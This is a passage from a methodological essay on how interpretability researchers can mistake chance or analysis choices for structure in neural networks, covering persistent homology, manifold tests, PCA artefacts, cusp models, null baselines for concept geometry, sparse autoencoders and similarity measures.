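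Other modellers had better data. Rosser describes a 1986 study by Fischer and Jammernegg, who fitted a cusp to American unemployment and expected inflation from June 1957 to June 1983 and placed its tip at about 7 percent on both scales. Expected inflation is hard to measure, but government statisticians define and publish the unemployment rate for purposes unrelated to catastrophe theory. Johnson and Lacher advised the US Navy to fund future projects only if the proposals named their variables, discussed which ones could and should be measured, and explained how.

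### How persistent homology finds a hole

Interpretability researchers can measure activations exactly, but a hole in a cloud of activations is not something they read off directly. They calculate it, usually with persistent homology:

1. Start with a distance threshold of zero, so that every point is a separate piece.
2. Raise the threshold, and join two points with a line once the distance between them is no more than the threshold.
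3. Whenever three points are all joined to one another, fill in the triangle between them.
4. Record the threshold at which each loop appears and the threshold at which filled triangles close it.

The loop's lifetime is the difference between those two thresholds. The simplest example is four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1.

| Threshold | Lines drawn | Separate pieces | Open loops |
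|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below 1.414 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 and above | The sides and both diagonals | 1 | 0 |

The loop appears at 1 and disappears at √2, or about 1.414, when the diagonals divide the square into triangles. Its lifetime is 0.414. (Some authors draw a ball around each point and use its radius as the threshold, which halves all these numbers.)

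Stretching a circle does not change its topology, but it does change the lifetime of the loop. In a 1 by 3 rectangle, the loop appears only at distance 3, when the long sides join, and disappears at 3.162. Its lifetime is 0.162, compared with 0.414 for the unit square, although the rectangle is larger. The evidence for a topological claim therefore depends on distances, even though the claimed property does not.

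### How an analyst can create or hide a hole

Before running the calculation, a researcher has to choose a layer, a set of inputs, a measure of distance, a sample size and perhaps a method for reducing the number of dimensions. Each choice can affect the result in either direction.

| Choice | How it can create a hole | How it can hide a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The researcher searches many layers and reports the one with a loop. | The researcher looks only at a layer where the loop has not yet formed. |
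| Inputs | Leaving out typical cases empties the middle of a filled disc. | Leaving out part of a ring breaks it. |
| Distance | Comparing only directions collapses a disc centred on zero into a circle. | Comparing only directions flattens a ring that lies to one side of zero into an arc. |
| Sample size | A small sample leaves gaps by chance. | A small sample misses part of the ring, or a large one includes a stray point in the middle. |
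| Dimension reduction | A coiled spring seen from the end looks like a circle. | A ring seen from the edge looks like a line. |

The weekday loop depends heavily on which days are included. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the loop would appear at 0.87 and disappear at 1.95. Without Wednesday, it would appear at 1.56, and its lifetime would fall from 1.08 to 0.39. Without Wednesday and Thursday, it would never appear, because no two of the remaining days are farther apart than Tuesday and Friday.

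An extra point can distort the result as much as a missing one. A point added at the centre of the unit square connects to all four corners at distance 0.707. When the sides connect at distance 1, the triangles they form with the centre fill immediately, so no loop appears.

Cosine distance, a common alternative to straight-line distance, compares only the directions of two points from the origin. Under cosine distance, the outline of a square with corners at (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2) becomes a short arc without a hole. The corners (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie in the same direction, so cosine distance treats them as one point, with the other two corners on either side of it.

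### Noise in hundreds of dimensions

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) contains the common rule that features that persist across many scales are genuine and short-lived ones are noise. This rule is reasonable in two or three dimensions but less reliable in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions of a language model's activations.

Suppose the unit square lies in a space with 768 dimensions, as many as GPT2's activations have, and each coordinate of each point contains independent random noise with standard deviation *s*. The noise adds about 2 × 768 × *s*² to the squared distance between any two points, which lengthens the sides proportionally more than the diagonals.

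| Noise in each entry | Loop appears near | Loop disappears near | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.47 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 2.20 | 2.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 4.04 | 4.17 | 0.12 |

With noise of 0.10, individual distances also vary randomly by about 0.1, nearly as much as the loop's lifetime, so the loop may fail to appear. The rule would then discard a real loop, because the noise in each entry is only a tenth of the length of a side, and someone who knew which two dimensions contained the square would still see it clearly.

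Averaging removes much of this noise. If a researcher averages 100 activations for each corner, noise of 0.10 falls to 0.01 and the lifetime returns to nearly its full value. This is a good reason to study each weekday's average activation instead of single activations. But Stewart warned that averaging can conceal relationships in which one setting allows several responses. If a model represented Sunday in one place in sentences about church and in another in sentences about football, the average would fall between them, where no sentence's activation lies.

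### What three studies of language models measured

Malhotra and colleagues, who tracked pieces and loops during fine-tuning, give an unusually full account of their choices. At each saved stage of training, they ran 250 prompts per condition through the model and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token (a word or part of a word) in five evenly spaced layers. They drew 64 samples of 160 points from each cloud of 250 and measured the straight-line distance between points. They then reduced each record of appearances and disappearances to 41 numbers: 19 about pieces, 21 about loops, and the ratio of loops to pieces.

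The repeated samples show whether a result depends on a few unusual prompts, but they are not 64 independent tests, because two samples of 160 from the same 250 prompts share about 102 prompts on average. The ratio of loops to pieces adds little to the loop count. Connecting 160 distinct points always takes 159 mergers, which the researchers count as pieces, so the ratio is the number of loops divided by 159.

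Malhotra and colleagues measured how fast the topology changes by calculating how far the features at one stage must move to match those at the next. This distance can increase even when the shape stays the same. If training doubled every activation, the loop in the unit square would appear at 2 instead of 1 and disappear at 2.828 instead of 1.414, which would count as a large change. Anyone who reports a burst of topological change should therefore also report how much the cloud grew or shrank.

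The researchers measured behaviour more coarsely, by counting refusals on 60 prompts with at most 64 generated tokens each. A refusal rate near one half then has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and a refusal that came after the 64th token would not count.

*TIPS* (2026), a study of ill-posed questions, uses a different kind of point cloud. Each point represents one token of a single question, taken at one layer before the model starts to answer. The method reduces the number of dimensions before detecting pieces and loops. The number of loops varies between questions and layers and can be zero.

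A cloud of this kind may have very few points. A loop needs at least four, so a question of a dozen tokens has few ways to form one. If ill-posed questions tend to differ in length from well-posed ones, that alone could change the number of loops. A researcher using loops to measure ill-posedness would have to compare questions of the same length or risk repeating the mistake of the Gartree study.

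In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, each point represents an attention head from one of the last 15 layers. Its coordinates are the weights the head gives to every pair of tokens, so a text of 100 tokens gives each point 10,000 coordinates. Distances between heads can grow with the length of the text. If two heads differ by the same amount at every token, quadrupling the length of the text doubles the distance between them and may double the lifetimes of any loops. Comparing lifetimes between texts therefore requires correcting for length.

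All three studies look for loops and use the same rule for joining points, but the points are prompts in one study, words in a question in another, and attention heads in the third. "The topology of a language model" could refer to any of these, so a result about one is not evidence for or against a result about another.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Many methods assume that a network's data lie on or near a manifold, a space that looks flat up close, like the surface of the Earth. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on token embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens before any further processing.

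Their test counts how many tokens lie within a given distance of a chosen one. Doubling the distance doubles the count on a line, multiplies it by 4 on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2^*d* in *d* dimensions. If you plot the log of the count against the log of the distance, the slope is the dimension. The slope should be constant if the tokens lie on a manifold that does not bend too sharply, so a significant change of slope is evidence that they don't.

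The researchers also tested a looser hypothesis, called a fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall with distance but not to rise. A strand of spaghetti fits this hypothesis because it is three-dimensional up close and nearly a line from further away.

The significance level was 0.001, so a single test of a perfectly smooth neighbourhood would wrongly reject smoothness one time in a thousand. The final column below applies that rate to the whole vocabulary.

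| Model | Tokens | Tokens that rejected the manifold | Number expected by chance at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 |

The last two columns are worryingly similar. Robinson and colleagues state that their reported p-values account for multiple testing. If the counts also use corrected values, chance would produce almost none of these rejections. If they use uncorrected values, most of the listed tokens could be false alarms, and so could patterns among them, such as the finding that GPT2's irregular tokens occur only at the beginnings of words.

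The main conclusion is more reliable than the list, because a manifold has to be smooth everywhere and one genuine exception is enough to refute the manifold claim. The smallest p-value for each model was between about 5 in a billion and 3 in ten million. Even without a correction, chance would produce a value that small in at most about one vocabulary in a hundred.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that the local dimension varies too much for a manifold. In GPT2, at short distances, a quarter of the estimates were 20 or less and half were 389 or more. The low estimates are plausible, but the high ones are hard to interpret. With a slope of 389, increasing the distance by less than 3 percent would take the number of tokens within it from one to the entire vocabulary. In Llemma7B, all three quartiles were 4,096, the number of entries in each embedding, which looks more like a limit of the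 method than a property of the tokens.

The researchers also acknowledge that the test is valid only at distances below the reach, which is small wherever a surface bends sharply. They estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a rejection may indicate a tight bend rather than a break in the surface. So they can test only whether a *gently curved* manifold fits.

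The paper illustrates the result with a picture of Mistral7B's embeddings, reduced from 4,096 dimensions to three, and points out sharp corners at "ember" and "P". The picture is weaker evidence than the statistical test. Whitney's 1955 work on folds and cusps implies that a smooth surface can have a sharply pointed outline when projected onto a plane, as a transparent doughnut does when viewed at a slant. The test avoids this problem because it uses distances in the full space.

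Robinson and colleagues infer that a prompt containing an irregular token will produce less stable answers, but they leave testing this to later work. That experiment would help settle whether the irregularities matter, because if the irregular tokens are just false alarms from uncorrected tests, they should not predict how stable the answers are.

### Pictures of training paths

Dimension reduction can be even more misleading when the points are successive stages of one training run. A network with 25 million parameters follows a path through 25 million dimensions. Researchers often draw this path using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. A plot of the first two directions usually shows a smooth curve, with turns that are easy to interpret as events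 in training.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same method does to a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction regardless of earlier steps. They proved that in a long walk with many more dimensions than steps, the *k*th component has a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²*k*²).

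The first component therefore has about 61 percent of the variance and the second about 15 percent. The walk has no preferred direction, but a researcher might easily conclude from these figures that its path is two-dimensional.

The curve is just as predictable. The position along the *k*th component at step *t* of *n* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*)/*k*. The first two components are as follows, with the first scaled to run from 1 to −1.

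| Part of the walk completed | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 75% | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 0.50 |

These points lie on a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Other pairs of components give more elaborate Lissajous curves, with loops and crossings. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found a very close match with the formula.

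The smoothness comes from the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points on the walk is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. Every long walk therefore has almost the same set of distances, and PCA, which depends only on those distances, produces almost the same curve each time.

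The researchers then trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, for 150,000 steps. Running PCA on its 25 million parameters was impractical, so they first projected the parameters at random into 30,000 dimensions. They analysed 1,500 consecutive steps from the beginning, the middle and the end of training, as well as every hundredth step of the whole run. The curves from the middle looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share of the variance. This larger share suggests that the network kept moving in a consistent direction for long periods.

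The curve looks much the same whether or not the network learns anything, so a turn in the curve can't show that a stage of learning has ended. The resemblance does not mean that training is random, because the network ended with 71 percent accuracy on images it had not trained on, which no random walk through its parameters would achieve.

A researcher can check a suspicious turn by repeating the analysis on a different part of training. In a random walk of 1,000 steps, the second component reverses at step 500. When only the first 600 steps are analyzed, the reversal moves to step 300. A turn caused by a real event at step 500 would stay at step 500.

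This problem matters for research on whether networks develop in stages. *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks* (Hoogland, 2024) argues that they do, and compares training to an embryo's "pluripotent" cells becoming "differentiated". The transformer study led by Hoogland and Wang marked stages by where the estimated learning coefficient levelled off, not by turns in a projected path. This avoids the PCA artefact, but the estimate has its own measurement problems.

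A measured distance can also rise and then level off without any change in the process that produces it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a random walk with a pull towards a minimum. If the pull removes 1 percent of the distance to the minimum at each step, a walk that starts at the minimum moves away for roughly 50 steps and then stays about seven step-lengths from it. A plateau is better evidence of a stage when a separate measurement, such as a test of the network's abilities, changes at the same time.

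### What to report and what to vary

| Choice | What to report | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of a concept | The records behind it and the evidence that they follow the concept | The weights and the items included |
| Inputs | How many, and how the researchers chose them | Leave out one group at a time; use new examples |
| Layer | Every layer examined, including those without the pattern | Neighbouring layers |
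| Distance | The formula and any rescaling or correction for length | Straight-line and cosine distance |
| Sample size | The number of points and the overlap between samples | Half as many points and twice as many |
| Dimension reduction | The method and the number of dimensions kept | More dimensions, or none removed |
| Holes | When each one appears and disappears | The lifetime required to count as real |
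| Training path | Which stages of training the plot includes | The first and last stage |

Some variation across layers is harmless, because a network might form a loop at one layer and remove it at a later one. A researcher who predicted the layer where the loop appears has good evidence. But five layers, two distances, three sample sizes and two methods of dimension reduction already allow 60 analyses. Anyone who publishes a loop found in one of them should report how many of the other 59 also showed it.

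## Compare the pattern with chance and with simpler models

A loop that appears in all 60 of those analyses is still weak evidence if random points would form one too. Testing this requires a null model, which is data or a network that lacks the claimed structure. A second check is whether a simpler model fits the data equally well. Catastrophe theorists needed this check most, because a cusp surface can fit many kinds of data.

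### Turning the cusp into a probability distribution

Sussmann and Zahler objected that some surface will fit any set of points. Rosser pointed out that this objection counts against every nonlinear model, but it still shows that a good fit means little by itself. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten points, whatever process produced them. The fit is informative only when the modeller compares it with the fit of other models and allows for how flexible each one is.

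Zeeman's surfaces did not permit this comparison, because they give exact resting states. Real measurements never lie exactly on a surface, and Thom's theorem doesn't specify how far away they may be. The statistician Loren Cobb solved this problem in the late 1970s by adding random pushes to the system. The state still moves downhill on the potential V, but noise keeps knocking it about. In the long run, the probability of finding the system near the state *x* is proportional to

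e^(−2V(x)/σ²),

where σ is the strength of the noise. For the cusp potential with σ² = 2, this is

e^(bx + ax²/2 − x⁴/4).

Each trough in the potential becomes a peak in the distribution, and the hump becomes a dip. At *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the two peaks are equal, each about 9.5 times as high as the dip between them. At *b* = 1, the upper peak is about 31 times as high as the lower one.

A statistician can now fit the model to data. For the dog, *a* and *b* would each be a weighted sum of measured rage and fear, and the statistician would choose the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood. A linear model and a logistic model, which follows an S-shaped curve, also have log-likelihoods, so all three can be compared on the same data. The logistic model is the stronger alternative to the cusp because a steep S-curve looks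 much like a jump. However, it predicts only one typical response at each setting, while the cusp sometimes predicts two.

The cusp usually has more parameters, which gives it an unfair advantage. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this:

BIC = *k* log *n* − 2 × log-likelihood,

where *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of observations and a lower score is better. With 200 observations, log *n* is 5.3, so two extra parameters raise the score by 10.6. They must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than 5.3 to be worth including.

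| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 6 | −250 | 531.8 |
| Cusp, slightly better fit | 8 | −246 | 534.4 |
| Cusp, clearly better fit | 8 | −244 | 530.4 |

In the second row the cusp fits better than the logistic model but still loses. The required improvement is not large. A gain of 5.3 makes each observation only about 2.7 percent more probable on average. (Half the BIC is the free energy formula from singular learning theory, with λ equal to half the number of parameters.)

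### Two peaks without a cusp

If a cusp model wins this comparison, the result shows that the data have two peaks where the model predicts them, but it doesn't show hysteresis. Given enough time, noise carries the system over the barrier between the two states in both directions, so the long-run distribution doesn't depend on where the system started. In a letter printed in Johnson and Lacher's report, Cobb warned that catastrophes are hard to detect reliably from measurements at a single time, and he expected researchers to make more use of time series.

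Two peaks in a distribution can also come from mixing two populations. The weights of a mixed group of chihuahuas and Great Danes have two peaks, but no dog's weight jumps from one to the other. Weighing the same dogs repeatedly would show that each stays near one peak.

The scale of measurement can also create peaks. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and a researcher converts each one to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The probabilities have two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98, although the scores have only one. A smooth relabelling can change the number of peaks in a distribution, even though it preserves the number of troughs in a potential. Interpretability researchers face this choice of scale whenever they plot a model's probabilities instead of the underlying scores.

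### The cusp's empirical record

Cobb had more reason than most to promote cusp models, but he wrote in 1983 that no "truly convincing" models of social phenomena containing catastrophes existed yet. He also thought genericity was useful only for picking out promising models. He argued that if a non-generic model fits the data better, researchers should find out why.

Fischer and Jammernegg used Cobb's method to study American unemployment and expected inflation. According to Rosser, they found that the economy jumped to the upper part of the surface in 1973–74, came down, jumped again at the end of 1977, and later returned gradually by going round the tip of the cusp. This is a neat use of the model's geometry, but the 26 years of data contain only two upward jumps. Monthly figures would not help much, because unemployment changes so little from month to month that they aren't independent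 observations, though the BIC would count them as independent.

Rosser reports that the psychologist Stephen Guastello, who himself defended catastrophe theory, criticised a rival fitting method called GEMCAT because it has too many parameters and can therefore produce false positives, detecting a cusp where there is none. Better statistics made the cusp testable but did not produce many successes. Cernevicius (2022), in *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences*, reviewed published applications and concluded that using these models in social science is "a difficult, niche case". This is a student thesis, so it carries limited weight, but its conclusion agrees with Cobb's assessment of four decades earlier.

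### What chance looks like in 4,096 dimensions

Interpretability researchers often report that two directions in activation space are nearly perpendicular, and conclude that the network represents two properties separately. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

Almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. We can rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is then the first coordinate of the second direction, written as a vector of length 1. The squares of its *n* coordinates add up to 1, so their average is 1/*n*. For a random direction, the cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*n*.

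| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range containing 95% of angles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 79° to 101° |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 87.5° to 92.5° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 88.2° to 91.8° |

A cosine of 0.01 in 4,096 dimensions is weak evidence of anything, but a cosine of 0.2 is much more surprising because it is nearly 13 standard deviations from zero.

This baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is rarely true of real activations. If a network's activations varied almost entirely within 100 of its 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.10, not 0.016. A cosine of 0.15 would then be unremarkable, although it would look significant under the original baseline. A safer baseline uses random directions with the same spread as the network's activations.

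### The claim that concepts form polytopes

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes a claim that depends heavily on this baseline. The paper studies the last step of a language model, where the model scores every token in its vocabulary and gives tokens with higher scores higher probabilities. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of that vector and the final activation.

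Suppose that adding a vector to the activation makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. The vector must raise the scores of "dog" and "cat" equally, or it would also change how likely one is relative to the other. So every animal word must have the same dot product with the vector. Park and colleagues used this to prove that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". For example, in two dimensions, if "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1), their difference is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal".

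They represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope (a flat-sided shape) with one alternative at each corner. Four alternatives give a tetrahedron. Triangles, tetrahedra and their counterparts in higher dimensions are called simplices.

The theorem holds only if exact vectors of this kind exist. Park and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce them, so they tested how closely the result holds in Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each group. The cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, as predicted.

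Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues whitened the token vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that the vectors spread equally in every direction. The result depends on this step, since they found that the cosines were not close to zero with the original vectors.

### The reanalysis with nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that whitening and high dimensionality would produce these results for almost any concepts. They ran the original code on three controls:

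- **Emotions:** joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.
- **Nonsense:** categories made of about a hundred unrelated objects each also gave right angles and simplices.
- **Random token vectors:** animal categories formed polytopes even when the vectors came from an untrained model.

The claim that four categories form a polytope, in this case a tetrahedron, rules out nothing. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never lie in one plane.

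The right angles have a similar explanation. Whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular, and it can make them exactly perpendicular if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. For example, suppose the words "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond" have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The parent category contains all six words, the child category contains the first three, and each category is represented by the average of its vectors.

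| | dog | sandwich | running | France | scientist | diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Child | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Child minus parent | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

The dot product of the first and last rows is 3/36 − 3/36 = 0, so the child-parent difference is exactly perpendicular to the parent, even though the categories are meaningless. Golechha and colleagues give a similar example but add the word vectors instead of averaging them, which makes this particular right angle disappear. Averaging is closer to Park and colleagues' definition, and the criticism holds when the vectors are averaged.

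### The reply and the improved controls

One of Park's co-authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the reanalysis. The co-author agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to new ones in a revised paper, but objected that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. When estimated, that vector had a cosine of 0.22 with the one for sadness, about ten standard deviations from zero, so the two are neither perpendicular nor opposite.

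The new baselines vary in strength. In one, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category and found cosines far from zero. They took this as a sign that the right angles are not a by-product of high dimensions. But random vectors in place of Gemma's would almost certainly give cosines far from zero too. If the child and the random parent are unrelated vectors of equal length, subtracting the parent from the child gives a vector whose cosine with the parent is about −0.71.

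In another, much better baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "France". The right angles survived because the child's words were still a subset of the parent's, as in the table above. The researchers then estimated each category from its own random 70 percent of words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed close to zero with the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

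That shift is about as large as expected. For perpendicular vectors of equal length, separate 70 percent samples should give a cosine of about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.16 when it has four times as many. The real vectors do not show the shift because words in the same category have similar vectors, so one sample of animal words gives nearly the same average as another. The control therefore shows that WordNet categories correspond to something in Gemma's token vectors.

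That is weaker than it may sound, because some of the agreement with the theorem is automatic for plain averages. If the child categories divide up the parent without overlapping, their differences from it average zero when weighted by category size, so the dot products of those differences with the parent must also average zero. Only the scatter around zero is informative. A narrow scatter means that mammals, birds and fish are all about equally "animal", as the theorem requires.

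Testing something other than the presence of corners can also make the polytope claim stronger. The theory predicts that words from each category should cluster at their own corner. Park and colleagues found that words they had left out of the estimate landed near the predicted value on average, while shuffled ones did not. A commenter on the earlier post drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but they were smaller than the ones the animals formed. So a polytope's position and size may be informative even though its existence is not.

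### A simpler source of the same geometry

Even if the hierarchy is real, it need not come from anything specific to large language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near one another. It uses word2vec, a much older and simpler method that gives each word a single vector based on its neighbours in text. In word2vec vectors for parts of the WordNet hierarchy, the leading principal components separate broad groups first and finer ones later, and the same pattern appears in language models. The study concludes that the hierarchical geometry is robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

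Unlike the nonsense categories and random vectors, which test whether there is any structure to explain, the word2vec comparison tests whether the explanation needs a large language model. A reduced version of Park and colleagues' account passes the first test, but the word2vec result leaves less for it to explain. To support their account over one based on word statistics, researchers would need to find a case where the two predict different angles.

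### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

For claims about what a network has learned, the natural null model is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Heap and colleagues used 64 times as many patterns as the activation has entries, or 262,144 patterns for an activation with 4,096 entries. For each activation, their autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest patterns and rebuilds the activation from them. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the rebuilt activations more accurate. Researchers hope that each pattern, called a latent, corresponds to one feature.

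Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of latents by hand, so researchers automate the job. A language model reads texts in which a latent is active and writes an explanation, such as "names of weekdays". It then judges whether the words marked in a set of texts fit the explanation. A score of 0.5 means it did no better than guessing, and 1 means it was always right.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random parameters, including some with the same mean and variance as the trained parameters. In another control, they gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word was represented by different numbers each time it appeared.

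In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near 0.5. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. Because these scores can overlap, a high score does not show that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because their later activations carry traces of the input word. Even an untrained network starts from the same vector whenever the input is "Tuesday". A latent that responds only to that word has an accurate and simple explanation, even though the network has learned nothing about days.

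Heap and colleagues checked this by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it stayed lower and did not rise in this way. The autoencoders had therefore found different things in the two kinds of network, but the standard scores did not show the difference.

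Trained and random networks may be easier to tell apart on data other than text. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that rare words often stand for rare concepts, so text has a structure that even a random network preserves, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

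### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found what looked like brain activity. They had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so a few appeared active by chance.

The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than the neuroscientists' mistake, which a standard correction could fix. For many questions about neural networks, a complete record of the computation is compatible with more than one explanation. The paper proposes treating interpretability claims as statistical claims about causes. This includes comparing the trained network with a random one, but that comparison can only rule out explanations that fit both networks equally well. If two explanations both fit the trained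 network better than the random one, the comparison can't show which is correct.

### Calibrating similarity between models

Chance similarity is also a problem when researchers compare two models. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that models approach a shared ideal representation as they grow, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) includes this claim among theories of how language models represent concepts. To test the claim, researchers give two models the same inputs and calculate how similar their activations are. But some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the activations are random.

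One common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses a table for each model showing how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs. It then measures how well the two tables agree. Random activations in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each input resembles only itself. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and they agree closely even though the models have nothing in common.

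Two unrelated sets of *n* random activations in *p* dimensions have an expected score of about *p*/(*n* + *p*), where a score of 1 would normally mean a perfect match.

| Dimensions | Chance score with 1,000 inputs | Chance score with 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Someone who tested wider and wider models on the same 1,000 inputs could therefore see "convergence" in pure noise. Real activations usually vary mostly within fewer dimensions, so their chance score is lower than the table suggests. The researcher has to measure it, which is easy to do by repeatedly shuffling one model's activations among the inputs and recalculating the score. If the unshuffled score is 0.85 and shuffled scores average 0.80, the result is only a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect match. A researcher who reports the best match among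 many pairs of layers should also take the best match among those pairs in each shuffle.

Another measure counts how often two inputs are near neighbours in both models. If each input has 10 nearest neighbours among 1,000 others, two unrelated models share about 1 percent of them by chance, however many dimensions the models have. If this measure rises with model size, the rise is therefore harder to attribute to the number of dimensions.

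Shuffling removes every connection between the two models, including trivial ones. Two models that both represent long texts differently from short ones would easily exceed the shuffled baseline. A claim that models converge on a shared representation of the world needs a stronger comparison, such as with word2vec or an untrained network on the same texts. If word co-occurrence produces much of the geometry in language models, two models trained on similar text should have similar geometry for that reason alone.

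### Matching the null model to the claim

A good null model keeps everything about the data except the structure in question.

| Claim | Null model or simpler rival | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A cusp describes some behaviour | A logistic curve; a mixture of two populations | The steep change; the two peaks |
| Two directions are unusually close to perpendicular | Random directions with the same spread as the activations | The number of dimensions in use |
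| Right angles reflect a hierarchy of concepts | Shuffled token vectors, with a separate sample for each category | The sizes of the categories and their overlap |
| A category forms a distinctive polytope | Nonsense categories with the same number of words | The number of corners |
| An autoencoder found learned features | The same network with random parameters of the same size | The design of the network and the text |
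| Two models represent inputs alike | Shuffled inputs, then word2vec | The shape of each cloud; then the word statistics |

Under the null model for the weekday loop, all 360 possible orders are equally likely. If a researcher searched 32 independent layers, at least one would show calendar order by chance about 8.5 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower because the layers of a real model resemble one another.

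A pattern may be real even if it scores no better than its null model. The measure may be too crude, as the autoencoder scores were, or there may be too little data to detect a difference. Random networks also do some processing, so the word identities an autoencoder finds in one are not necessarily artifacts. But the researcher can't cite that score as evidence of learning.

A pattern can also be useful to the network without being unusual. Superposition, for example, depends on random directions being nearly perpendicular, which keeps the interference between features small. Even if two features are no closer to perpendicular than two random directions would be, the network could still be relying on the angle between them.

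## Test the geometry by intervention

A pattern can also be far stronger than chance and still play no part in a network's computation. Suppose one layer stores the day of the week in two places, and the next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. A researcher could read the day equally well from either place, and both would pass every comparison with shuffled data, but only the first affects the output. To find this out, the researcher has to change each one and see whether the output changes. This is called an intervention, a deliberate change to a system's internals or conditions made to test a causal claim.

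This gap between presence and use is an old problem. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued many kinds of information that simple classifiers could extract from activations, such as sentence length and grammatical category. They add that what can be concluded from the presence of that information still needs careful thought.

### Reversing the path

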